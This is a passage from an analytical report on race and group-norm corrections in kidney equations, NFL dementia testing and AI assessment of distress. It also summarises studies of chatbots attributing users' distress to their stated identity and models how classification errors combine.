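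The next major version, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black. An estimate below 60 usually counts as a sign of chronic kidney disease. An estimate of 55 would fall below that threshold, but for a patient recorded as Black it became 55 × 1.159, or about 64, which is above it.

The equation used whatever race was on the record. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes concerns about the lack of a standard way to categorise race and about how to apply the multiplier to people who identify as multiracial. Someone with one Black parent could have a result of 55 or 64, depending on which race a receptionist recorded, and the equation had no value in between.

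The people most clearly at risk were Black patients with failing kidneys. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to about 20. If a Black patient had an unadjusted estimate of 18, the multiplier would have raised it to nearly 21, and the patient would have had to get sicker before accruing any time. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a study that followed Black patients with kidney disease, the multiplier raised estimates by only 4.8 points on average, but without it, estimates fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

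Defenders said that the multiplier reduced bias and improved the equation's performance, according to *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR*, which is critical of using race. The paper also notes that studies had found higher creatinine in African Americans with kidney disease, which body composition did not fully explain. Underestimating kidney function can do harm too, because doctors reduce the doses of some drugs, or avoid them, when a patient's kidneys are weak.

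Unlike distress, kidney function can be measured directly, so researchers could test the defenders' claim, but their results conflicted. The study of transplant delays found that estimates *without* the multiplier matched direct measurements better, while an earlier analysis had found the opposite, possibly because only the later study examined different levels of kidney function separately. Near the threshold for transplant referral, the estimates with the multiplier were too high. A correction can therefore make estimates more accurate across a whole population but less accurate for the people whose treatment depends on them.

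In 2020, the American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation set up a task force that spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating kidney function. It recommended a version of the equation that researchers had re-estimated without race. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the US transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations from June 2022. That rule did not help Black patients already on the waiting list, and in January 2023 the network began requiring hospitals to correct those patients' waiting times.

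*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that simply deleting the multiplier would put about 981,000 more Black adults below 60, raising the share with kidney disease at that level from 5.8% to 10.4%. Whether those people had gone undiagnosed or would now be wrongly diagnosed depends on whether the estimates with or without the multiplier were right.

### The NFL concussion settlement

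The second case involves tests of thinking and memory used in the National Football League's (NFL) settlement of about $1 billion with retired players who had brain injuries. To receive an award for dementia, a player had to show that his abilities had declined. Few players had test results from before their careers, so clinicians compared each player's scores with a norm for people like him. Dale (2021) reported in *NFL pledges to halt ‘race-norming,’ review concussion claims of Black players* that some of those norms differed by race and were based on the assumption that Black players had started out with lower cognitive functioning.

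Suppose, with invented numbers, that two retired players, one White and one Black, both score 34 on a test with a standard deviation of 10. If the norm is 50 for White players and 44 for Black players, the White player is 1.6 standard deviations below the norm for his group and the Black player is 1.0 below the norm for his. If the cutoff for an award is 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, the White player qualifies and the Black player doesn't, although they did equally well on the test.

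BET's *NFL To Cease ‘Race-Norming’ Following $1 Billion Concussion Settlement* (2021) explains that medical researchers designed the norms in the 1990s to give dementia patients more appropriate treatment. A lower norm can keep doctors from diagnosing dementia in a healthy person who scores poorly because of bad schooling, but in the settlement a sick person could lose an award because of the same adjustment. Critics argued that the norms had never been suitable for assessing legal damages.

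Two Black former players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued. Critics estimated that the adjustments might have kept hundreds of Black players with dementia from awards averaging $500,000 or more, according to WHYY's *NFL agrees to end race-based brain testing in $1B settlement*. The league promised in June 2021 to stop using the norms, and the following year a judge approved a revised plan that let players have their old tests rescored or, in some cases, take new ones. *Judge approves fix to stem race bias in NFL concussion deal* put the possible cost to the league at $100 million or more. The replacement banned race-based norms and demographic estimates, "whether Black or white", as quoted in Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*.

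The league admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that the norms had not made it harder for Black players to qualify. A Washington Post investigation disputed that claim after reviewing three players' records. Genetic Literacy Project's *How race-norming prevented NFL players with concussion-related symptoms from dementia diagnoses* (2021) reprints part of the investigation. The league's position is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because lowering the norm for one group makes every member's decline look smaller, which can only hurt the claims of players near the cutoff.

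Both medical corrections made Black people look healthier than the unadjusted numbers did. In a distress system, a negative correction would do the same. A positive one would make Black writers look more distressed, so its typical victims would be people who receive a welfare check, a referral or a note on their file that they didn't need. Both medical corrections also relied on a person's recorded race, whereas a dialect-based system would have to guess it.

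### Right on average and wrong for most people

A norm can be exactly right for a group and still predict individual members' scores poorly. In Patel's data, the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores among Black respondents was 4.41, more than 70 times the difference between the Black and White averages, so knowing someone's race would barely help a clinician predict their score.

That figure describes how much reported depression varies from person to person. A distress correction depends on how much hidden distress varies, which is harder to measure and which none of these studies measured. A hypothetical group of ten shows why this variation matters. Six members report their distress accurately, and four understate it by five points. The average understatement is two points, so the system's norm is correct, and it adds two points to everyone's score.

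| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Six open members | Correct | 2 points too high |
| Four reticent members | 5 points too low | 3 points too low |
| Average size of error | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Average squared error | 10 | 6 |

The correction is right on average and wrong for all ten people. Before it, six readings were correct. Whether it helped depends on how one counts errors. The average size of the error went up, but the average squared error went down, because squaring gives more weight to the large errors that the correction reduced. If *c* is the correction and *u* is how much each person understates,

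average squared error = variance of *u* + (average of *u* − *c*)².

The best choice of *c* removes the second term but leaves the first, the within-group variation, at 6. No single number added to everyone's score can reduce it.

The consequences look worse when the service has to make a decision. Suppose all ten members have a true distress of 7, and the service calls a counsellor when its reading reaches 6. The six open members get one even without the correction. The four reticent members, whom the correction was designed to help, go from a reading of 2 to a reading of 4, so they still don't get one. If everyone's true distress is instead 5, nobody needs a counsellor, but the correction raises the six open members' readings to 7 and all six get one.

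Real groups probably don't split so neatly. If understatement instead follows a bell curve with an average of two points, adding two points makes the system's reading less accurate for anyone who understates by less than one. How many people that affects depends on how spread out the curve is.

| Standard deviation of understatement | Members whose reading gets worse | Members whose reading is still more than 1 point out |
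|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% | 32% |
| 2 points | 31% | 62% |
| 4 points | 40% | 80% |

These figures assume that the system reads the text perfectly and assigns everyone to the right group. Even then, once the standard deviation is as large as the average, most corrected readings are off by more than a point.

### The case for correcting

The first row of that table is also the best argument for a correction. If members of a group all understate their distress by roughly the same amount, adding that amount makes 84% of the readings more accurate. Leaving the readings alone is also a choice, equivalent to setting the correction at zero. With a cutoff of 6 and a uniform understatement of two points, every member whose true distress is between 6 and 8 would not get a counsellor, while people from other groups with the same distress would. This would happen even though the service treated everyone's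 words alike and nobody intended to discriminate.

Vaughn-Coaxum and colleagues warn that unadjusted measures may lead to errors when researchers haven't established that the measures work equally well across groups. For example, anyone who took the raw answers to the survey in China and Mexico at face value would have concluded that Chinese citizens had more political influence than Mexican citizens.

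The argument is strongest for decisions about whole populations. A health authority deciding how many counsellors a district needs can work with averages, because errors in opposite directions for different people largely cancel. If reports from one district are two points too low on average, ignoring this would leave the district short of staff year after year. King and colleagues developed vignettes largely for such comparisons.

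The case for a group-norm correction is weaker for decisions about one person, because errors can't cancel out across people. The correction would need evidence of how much the group understates its distress on average, and evidence that its members do so by similar amounts. The depression questionnaires provide neither for Black Americans. They show small or mixed differences, and they can't detect a general reluctance to admit distress.

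## How chatbots bring group assumptions into replies to distress

A chatbot may adjust for a user's group even when nobody has measured a norm for that group or asked for a correction. Researchers can look for such informal corrections by changing one fact about the user and comparing the replies.

### One sentence added to the same post

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *CompAlssionate Other* with 654 Reddit posts expressing suicidal thoughts, 153 about loneliness or feeling unloved, and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. They left out any post that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

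The researchers then made fifteen new versions of each post by adding a sentence such as "I'm Black." at the start and changing nothing else. Nine versions stated a marginalised identity and four a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). The other two gave an occupation, student or teacher, to show the effect of adding any personal detail. Six models, instructed to be helpful and empathetic, replied to the original post and all fifteen new versions.

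The post stated the writer's group, so the models didn't have to infer it from dialect. They might behave differently if they did.

Each model was about equally safe whichever identity the writer stated. The models recognised suicide risk at rates from 50% (Phi-4-mini) to 96–98% (Gemini-3.8-Flash), but each model's rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by less than two percentage points. The rates at which each model gave crisis resources, such as a helpline number, also differed by less than two points. No model refused to engage significantly more often with marginalised writers.

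The explanation of the writer's distress changed. The researchers counted replies that presented the stated identity as a cause of the distress, although the post had made no such link. For suicidal posts, the table shows the percentage of replies that did this.

| Stated identity | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGemma | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 14.4 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
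| Trans | 6.9 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Black | 5.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gay | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Latino | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Disabled | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Lesbian | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Bisexual | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Muslim | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority identities (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
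| None | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Another model, GPT-5-nano, did the counting. One of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions and disagreed with one. Still, GPT-5-nano flagged 1.7% of Gemini's replies to posts with no stated identity, so rates of one or two percent may be mostly noise. Gemini's and Qwen's rates for Black, trans and immigrant writers are well above that.

Rates were higher for the posts without suicidal content, which are the closest match to the invented message. Across all six models, 6.6% of replies blamed the writer's distress on being Black and 14.3% on being an immigrant, compared with 0.3% for being White. Suicidal posts may prompt a standard crisis reply with less speculation about the cause, although Gemini blamed immigrant status in 34% of its replies to self-harm posts, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

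Of the six models, Gemini was the best at recognising suicide risk, but it was also one of the two that most often blamed the writer's identity. Phi-4-mini was the worst at recognising risk and almost never blamed identity. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor who checked only for safe replies would have rated Gemini highly and missed how often it blamed identity.

### Sympathy that replaces the writer's account

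One writer had always supported their friends, but nobody noticed the writer's pain after their only close friend died. A model's reply to the original post described this as a common tragedy of one-sided friendships. When the post included "I'm Black", the reply described the experience as especially common for Black people, whom others often expect to be "strong". The same stereotype of endurance might lead a designer to add two points to a Black writer's score.

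Another writer was worried about rent. When the post began "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries". When it began "I'm an immigrant", the reply was almost identical but mentioned "your immigration status" instead.

Goel and colleagues call this pattern compassionate othering. They took the term from research on how medical students wrote about refugee patients. The students expressed concern but defined the patients by the hardship they assumed refugees had suffered. A chatbot can likewise reply warmly but replace the user's explanation of their distress with a common assumption about their group.

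Attributing a writer's distress to stigma or discrimination because of their group relies on much the same reasoning as a group-norm correction. Stigma and discrimination do contribute to distress in marginalised groups, but this doesn't show why a particular writer is distressed.

One fair objection is that people usually mention things for a reason. Someone who opens a message about despair with "I'm an immigrant" may be hinting that it matters, and a human listener might think so too. The occupations in the test weaken this objection, because being a student is also a plausible source of stress, yet it was given as a cause in no more than 1.4% of any model's replies. The objection still has some force, because the researchers inserted the sentence where a real writer might not have put it. They also note that an explanation with no support in the post could still be true.

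The study didn't ask the models for a distress score, and the nearest measure, recognition of suicide risk, hardly changed. In the invented support service, there's no sign that adding "I'm Black" would have changed whether the writer got a counsellor, though it might have changed what the chatbot told them about their own life.

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 50 real counselling questions to ChatGPT 5.3 in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*. They ran each question three times with no stated identity, three times with a straight identity and three times with an LGBTQIA+ one. The guidance was about equally complete and supportive across the three conditions, but ChatGPT was much more likely to mention an LGBTQIA+ identity than a straight one. When the stated identity was LGBTQIA+, it also made more unsupported assumptions and occasionally used a stereotype. The researchers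 counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three runs, so a single reply would show it less often.

### A prompt written with clinicians

Goel and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt they had developed with a clinician. They told the model to sort each message silently into one of three levels of concern and follow that level's instructions. For a crisis, the reply had to be under about 150 words, point to emergency help and leave out general advice.

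This greatly reduced the assumptions about marginalised identities. Across the six models, the share of replies that blamed the writer's identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% for suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% for self-harm posts. Safety also improved, and 93% to 100% of replies included crisis resources.

The prompt never mentions identity, so the models weren't following an instruction to avoid it. More likely, short, structured replies leave little room to speculate about causes. If so, the models might speculate again in a longer conversation, but the study tested only single replies. Disability was an exception. With the new prompt, Qwen still blamed it in 2.8% of replies to suicidal posts, down from 3.4%, and MedGemma blamed it slightly more often.

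### The emotion a model reads

A stated identity can also change which emotion a model reads in a text. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models 300 people's accounts of emotional experiences, with the emotion words hidden, and asked what each person had felt. The models saw each account with and without a stated age, gender or culture. The researchers used a published word list to convert the answers into intensities of eight basic emotions, then calculated

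shift = intensity with the identity − intensity without it.

This is close to a direct measurement of *c(g)*, the correction for group *g*, in a model that nobody had told to make one.

LLaMA-3-70B gave lower anger ratings when the person was described as coming from a "Confucian" culture, a category that covers much of East Asia. When culture was the only stated trait, the shift was −0.035, which is small but not trivial, since most intensities in the word list are between 0 and 0.2. The shift also contradicted the survey data on real people that the researchers used for comparison, so it looks more like a stereotype than an accurate norm. The age shifts matched earlier psychological research better, with more intense emotions for young people and less intense ones for older people.

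The model's adjustment for one trait also depended on which other traits were stated. LLaMA-3-70B read slightly more anger when told only that the person was a woman (+0.007), but slightly less when also told the person's age and culture (−0.006). For men, the adjustment went from −0.005 to +0.003. These effects are tiny, but they suggest that an auditor couldn't measure a single adjustment for women and subtract it from every reading.

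The models also named the correct emotion only 12% to 18% of the time, partly because they could answer with any word. The study did not cover race or dialect.

### Real posts and real conversations

Earlier research compared replies to real posts by different people. For *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) collected posts from Reddit mental health forums and had GPT-4 guess each writer's race. GPT-4 also wrote replies, which smaller classifiers scored for empathy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

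Replies to writers GPT-4 classified as Black scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to White writers or writers of unknown race, depending on the prompt and the comparison (the abstract gives 13% as the upper figure). For Asian writers, the gap was 5% to 17%. Human replies on Reddit had a similar gap, averaging 0.447 for apparently Black writers and 0.503 for apparently White ones.

But the posts differed in more than race. GPT-4 could guess a writer's race only from clues in the post, and posts with such clues may be about different problems. When the researchers added clues to 11 neutral posts, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or a mention of natural hair, the gap mostly disappeared. Average empathy scores for GPT-4's replies ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for replies from paid human volunteers. A test with only 11 posts could easily miss a small effect, but the result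 suggests that much of the original gap came from what people wrote about.

A higher empathy score isn't always better, because a model could raise its score by making more assumptions about the writer. The scoring system gives credit for interpreting the writer's experience, and Goel and colleagues note that blaming someone's loneliness on expectations of Black people would count as an interpretation.

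GPT-4 still showed significant gaps between racial groups when told not to use race, gender or age. Telling it to use these attributes removed the significant gaps, although this worked less reliably on two other models.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their own demographics. They ended the conversations with identically worded questions, such as whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor, and recorded how Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered. A doctor had confirmed that the answers to the medical questions shouldn't depend on who was asking.

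Llama's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on slightly under half of the medical questions. Both models tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. They also recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users, though the largest average difference was just over $400. Tonneau and colleagues found the opposite for users whom models took to be Black.

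"Slightly under half" sounds worse than it is because it counts any statistically significant difference, and with thousands of conversations even a very small difference can be significant. The researchers also picked the medical questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show.

The study's design can't separate how people wrote from what they wrote about, although the paper's title attributes the results to the way people talk. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and different groups may have chosen different topics. Topic influenced later advice in the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues. The results also aren't evidence about AAE, since the great majority of the Black participants were from Africa.

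### Reworded patient accounts

Clinicians also react to how patients express themselves, so a fair test of a model should compare it with humans. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Some patient accounts kept their original wording. In others, a language model had added hedges such as "sort of" and "maybe", or expressive words such as "wow" and "really". Other versions changed or removed the patient's gender, but none changed the patient's race or used a dialect.

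The students and the models decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The researchers concluded that rewording affected the models more than the students. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original account (*a*) predicts the answer to the reworded one (*b*):

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

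This is a questionable measure of stability, because it also depends on how varied the answers are. A student who sends half of the patients home and changes one answer in five after the rewording scores about 0.28 bits. A model that never sends anyone home scores zero, even though it hasn't changed any answers. The real models hardly ever recommended managing at home, so their low scores may partly reflect this uniform caution.

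A simpler measure is how often the majority answer among the students matched the majority answer among the models. The table shows this for the question about managing at home.

| Accounts | Original | With hedges | With expressive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions from Reddit | 54% | 62% | 84% |
| Cancer cases with patients' questions | 38% | 54% | 94% |

The models were already reluctant to recommend managing at home, so the jump in the last column probably means that expressive wording made the *students* more cautious. They may have been right to react, since "really bad pain" describes something worse than "bad pain". But the result makes it hard to say that only models respond to style.

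When the students read a summary that GPT-4 had written from a simulated conversation, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often than when they read the original case. Counsellors at a support service might likewise treat messages as less urgent if a chatbot summarised the messages for them.

### Three explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a model rates the invented message 5 in SAE but 4 in AAE. It may have inferred that the writer is Black and applied a group norm, assuming that Black writers express distress strongly. Or the grammar itself may have made the writer seem aggressive or incoherent, which is dialect prejudice. The model may also have understood the message less well, for example by taking "I be up all night" to mean one night.

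The same wrong score can have different causes, which need different fixes. For example, hiding the writer's race from the model would not stop it from misreading a verb. The table shows how researchers could tell these causes apart.

| Change to the message | Group norm | Dialect prejudice | Poorer understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "I'm Black" to the SAE version | Score falls | No change | No change |
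| Add "I'm White" to the AAE version | Score rises | Little change | No change |
| Add an SAE translation below the AAE version | Little change | Little change | Score rises |

Real results would be less clear-cut, because a model could make all three errors at once and might only partly rely on what the writer states about themselves.

Goel and colleagues and Malik and colleagues ran tests like the one in the first row. They kept the wording of each account the same, so dialect prejudice and misunderstood grammar can't explain the changes they found. The models were responding to the stated group. But this design can't show whether a model's assumption about a group is accurate. Checking that requires independent information about how the group's members feel, and Malik and colleagues' comparison with survey data is only a rough version of such a check.

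Matched guise probing doesn't separate the three explanations, because an AAE text and its SAE version differ in grammar, in the prejudices they trigger and in what they suggest about the writer's race. Studies of real posts and conversations are even harder to interpret, since the subject matter varies too.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested a stated Black identity and AAE wording separately and found that they affected models differently, so a result for "I'm Black" may not apply to someone who writes in AAE. Bui and colleagues say that finding the source of the bias against German dialect writing will take deeper analysis. None of these studies ran all three tests on messages about distress.

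### When the writer brings up their identity

A chatbot that never mentioned identity would fail some users. If the writer of the invented message added that a supervisor keeps mocking how they talk, discrimination would be part of their account, and a reply that dealt only with sleep would ignore it. Goel and colleagues agree that attention to such stress can be good care. Since they excluded posts that already mentioned identity, their results don't show how well models respond when a writer connects their distress to their identity.

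A reply to someone in distress can acknowledge their identity, explore whether it matters to the problem, or assert that it is the cause. Guidance for clinicians who treat people from many cultures favours exploring. In the Cultural Formulation Interview, for example, the clinician asks how the patient understands the problem, which a chatbot could also do.

Even an uninvited suggestion can help if it lets someone name a problem they hadn't recognised. Offering a specialist helpline is less presumptuous than offering a diagnosis because it makes no claim about the cause. In reply to suicidal posts, the models suggested an identity-specific resource to 15–19% of LGBTQ+ writers and 8% of Black writers, but to fewer than 1% of immigrants, whose distress they most often attributed to identity. The clinician-written prompt made models engage less with identity in general, so it may have removed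 some useful suggestions along with the unfounded explanations.

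## How the errors add, cancel or multiply

Misreading a dialect, guessing the wrong group and applying a badly fitting norm can all affect the same person's score. The model below shows how these errors combine. Both it and its numbers are illustrative, because no published study appears to have measured all three together for dialect and distress.

### The error in one person's score

Let *d* be the writer's true distress, *u* the amount by which they underreport it, *m* the amount by which the system misreads their dialect, and *e* random noise. The system's reading is

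r = d − u + m + e.

With the correction for the guessed group, *ĝ*, the estimate is r + c(ĝ). Subtracting the true distress gives the error:

error = c(ĝ) − u + m + e.

If *g* is the writer's real group, adding and subtracting c(g) separates the error into four parts:

error = [c(ĝ) − c(g)] + [c(g) − u] + m + e.

The first bracket is the error from using the wrong group's correction, and it is zero when the guess is right. The second is the writer's departure from their own group's norm, and it is zero only if the writer underreports by exactly the amount the system assumes. The last two parts are dialect misreading and noise.

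Only the noise fits the classical model of measurement error. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* describes that model as one where errors average zero and are unrelated to a person's other characteristics. Averaging many messages from one writer shrinks such errors, but it doesn't shrink the error from misreading dialect, which recurs for as long as the person writes that way.

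In the table, every writer has a true distress of 6 out of 10, and there is no noise. The correction is 0 for group A and +2 for group B, whose members underreport by two points on average.

| Writer | Guessed group | Reading | Estimate | Wrong group's correction | Departure from norm | Misreading | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B member, underreports by 2, writes AAE | B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
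| 2. B member, underreports by 2, writes SAE | A | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3. A member, reports fully, uses AAE features | B | 7 | 9 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| 4. A member, reports fully, uses AAE features | B | 5 | 7 | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 5. B member, reports fully, writes AAE | B | 6 | 8 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 6. B member, reports fully, writes SAE | A | 6 | 6 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The correction works for writer 1, the kind of person it was designed for. Writer 2 has the same distress and the same habit of understating it, but gets no correction because they write in SAE. Writer 5's score is still two points too high even though the system read the message accurately and guessed the right group, so a better detector would not help.

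Writer 6 gets the right score only because the system guessed the wrong group. A better detector would raise that score to 8. It would also raise writer 2's score from 4 to the correct 6. Teaching the system to read AAE accurately would make writer 4's score worse, because the misreading currently offsets half of the unneeded correction. Fixing one step can therefore make the system more accurate on average but less accurate for some people.

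### When errors cancel

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, found a similar trade-off when they gave language models information about a writer's group. They used 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Members of each group, who knew which forum the posts came from, rated the distress as none, mild, or moderate or worse. The researchers combined these ratings into one label per post.

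The open models the researchers tested tended to rate distress higher than the group did. The researchers then told the models which community each post's author came from and asked them to adopt its perspective. For the men's forum, the share of posts rated too high fell from 27% to 24%, but the share rated too low rose from 12% to 18%, so total errors rose. For the women's forum, the share rated too low rose from 8% to 17%, but total errors fell slightly, as they did in the other four forums.

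In the formula's terms, the models started with a positive *m*, and the information about the group acted like a negative *c*, which cancelled the original error on some posts and overcorrected on others. The comparison is loose because the researchers told the models the group instead of having them guess it. The labels also record how members of the group read each post, which may differ from how its author felt.

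The direction of the original error depended on the model. With no information about the group, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 28.5% of posts too high and 9.2% too low, while Claude Opus 4 rated 9.6% too high and 33.7% too low. Adding points would have tended to improve Claude's ratings and worsen Gemini's. Both models are old now, but a service that switched models and kept its two-point correction could still make its scores worse, even if it had correctly estimated how much the group underreports.

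### When errors multiply

In the formula above, the errors add, but they multiply if the system corrects its readings by a factor. Suppose members of group B report two thirds of their distress, so the system multiplies their readings by 1.5. A member with a true distress of 6 reports 4, and 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is correct. But if the system over-reads the message by one point, the estimate is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, so a misreading of 1 becomes an error of 1.5. If the system had added two points instead, the error would have stayed at 1.

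When the AI adjusts its reading of distress by multiplying it by a factor, the effect of a wrong guess about group also depends on how far off that reading was. For example, a group A member might have a true distress of 6 and report all of it.

| What goes wrong | Estimate with + 2 | Error | Estimate with × 1.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reading by 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong group | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
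| Both | 9 | 3 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

If the system adds a correction, the combined error is the sum of the separate errors. If it multiplies by a factor instead, the combined error is half a point larger than that sum, because the system also multiplies the misreading. The estimate is now above the maximum of the scale.

Multiplying by a factor still has one clear advantage, which is that it leaves a reading of zero at zero, while adding two points would assign some distress to a person who has none. The better choice depends on whether people hold back a fixed amount of their distress or a fixed share of it, which the questionnaire studies described earlier didn't measure.

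The old kidney equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159, and the number of points this added varied greatly with the patient's condition. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, the factor raised estimates by an average of 3.1 points for patients whose measured kidney function was between 15 and 20, and by 5.8 points for those between 40 and 45. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* reports that the average estimate among Black American adults was 102.8 with the factor and 88.1 without it, a difference of almost 15 points. Because low kidney scores mean worse health, the factor changed the sickest patients' scores least. A similar factor on a distress scale, where high scores are worse, would change the most distressed people's scores most.

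The chance that every step is right can also come from multiplication. Suppose a system reads the message correctly 80% of the time, guesses the right group 60% of the time, and applies a norm that fits the writer 75% of the time. If these successes are independent, all three happen together

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.36

of the time, or 36%. Three steps that each work more often than not would then all work for only about a third of writers.

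That calculation assumes that the three steps succeed or fail independently. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines independent errors in epidemiology by the same condition, that the probability of a combination of classifications equals the product of the separate probabilities. Without independence, all three steps could succeed for anywhere from 15% to 60% of writers. The share is 60% if the other two steps succeed whenever the system guesses the right group. It is 15% if no writer has more than one failure, because the failure rates of 20%, 40% and 25% then add up to 85%. The 36% is also not the share of correct scores, because errors can cancel, as they did for writer 6.

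### A norm estimated from guessed groups

Errors can also multiply in a different way and distort the norm, if designers estimate it from people whose group they have guessed. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) derives this error for American voter records, in which researchers often guess race from surnames and addresses. Many women take their husband's surname, so an Asian woman married to a white man may be misclassified as white.

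Let *q* be the share of a racial group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. Let *a*₁ be the average probability that the method gives to the correct race for other women in the group, and *a*₂ the same probability for the women with those surnames. Finally, let *δ* be the difference between the two sets of women on whatever the researcher is measuring. Ignoring outsiders whom the method places in the group, the error in the group's average is

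bias = δ · q(1 − q)(a₁ − a₂) / [q·a₂ + (1 − q)·a₁].

The error disappears if no women have such surnames, if the method recognises both sets equally well, or if the two sets don't differ on the outcome. In practice, the two sets did differ on the outcome. Dasanaike checked guesses against voters' self-reported race in six southern states and found that a leading method for estimating group averages made the gender gap in party preference among Asian voters look nearly twice as large. The method is meant to correct for mistaken guesses, but it assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race and location are known.

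The same algebra applies to dialect, with members who write in SAE in place of women with their husband's surname. Suppose half of group B writes in SAE. A detector recognises 80% of the members who write AAE but only 20% of those who write SAE. The AAE writers understate their distress by three points and the SAE writers by one. The true average is two points, but among the members the detector finds, it is

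(0.5 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2.6.

Whether the extra 0.6 does harm depends on how the service uses the norm. The right average for members found by that same detector is 2.6. If the service instead asked users for their race and added 2.6 points for everyone in group B, it would overcorrect on average.

### One feature, two errors

The grammar in a message can affect both the AI's reading of distress and its guess about the writer's group, so the two errors are unlikely to be independent. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, distinguishes errors that share a cause from errors in which one variable affects the measurement of another. In one of his examples, societies with good record-keeping leave better evidence of both their religious beliefs and their social complexity, so a historian could see a link between the two that comes only from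 the records.

A system that judges distress might read anger into a message because it contains habitual "be", and also guess from it that the writer is African American. If a detector then passes the label "AAE" to the language model, the label can change the reading too, as it did in tests by Kondapally and colleagues. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty when people report both their exposure to a hazard and their illness on one questionnaire. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this as an exception to the rule of thumb that random misclassification makes effects look smaller.

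The Los Angeles tweets provide some evidence that the two errors share a cause. Dorn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between a tweet's dialect density and the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood it came from. The stronger models' false anger rates more than doubled on tweets with high dialect density. A system that inferred race from dialect density would therefore tend to classify writers as African American on the texts where it was most likely to detect anger wrongly. But neighbourhood figures can't show how often both errors would affect the same person.

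An invented example shows why it matters whether the two errors affect the same people. Suppose 100 members of group A all report their distress fully. The system wrongly places 20 of them in group B, which adds two points to its reading of their distress, and it misreads 20 of them by one point. In the independent rows, misreading is equally common among people placed in the right and wrong groups, so four people are affected by both errors. In the other rows, both errors affect the same 20 people.

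| Misreading | Overlap | People with both errors | People with only one | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Independent | 4 | 32 | 0.6 | 1.16 |
| +1 | Same 20 people | 20 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.80 |
| −1 | Independent | 4 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| −1 | Same 20 people | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The overlap doesn't change the average error, but it changes who bears it. When both errors raise the score, five times as many people end up three points too high. When they oppose each other, the overlap helps, because every misassigned person is only one point out. In statistical terms, if *W* is the error from the wrong group's correction,

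variance of (W + m) = variance of W + variance of m + 2 × covariance of W and m.

The covariance is positive when the two errors tend to push the score the same way and negative when they tend to push it in opposite directions.

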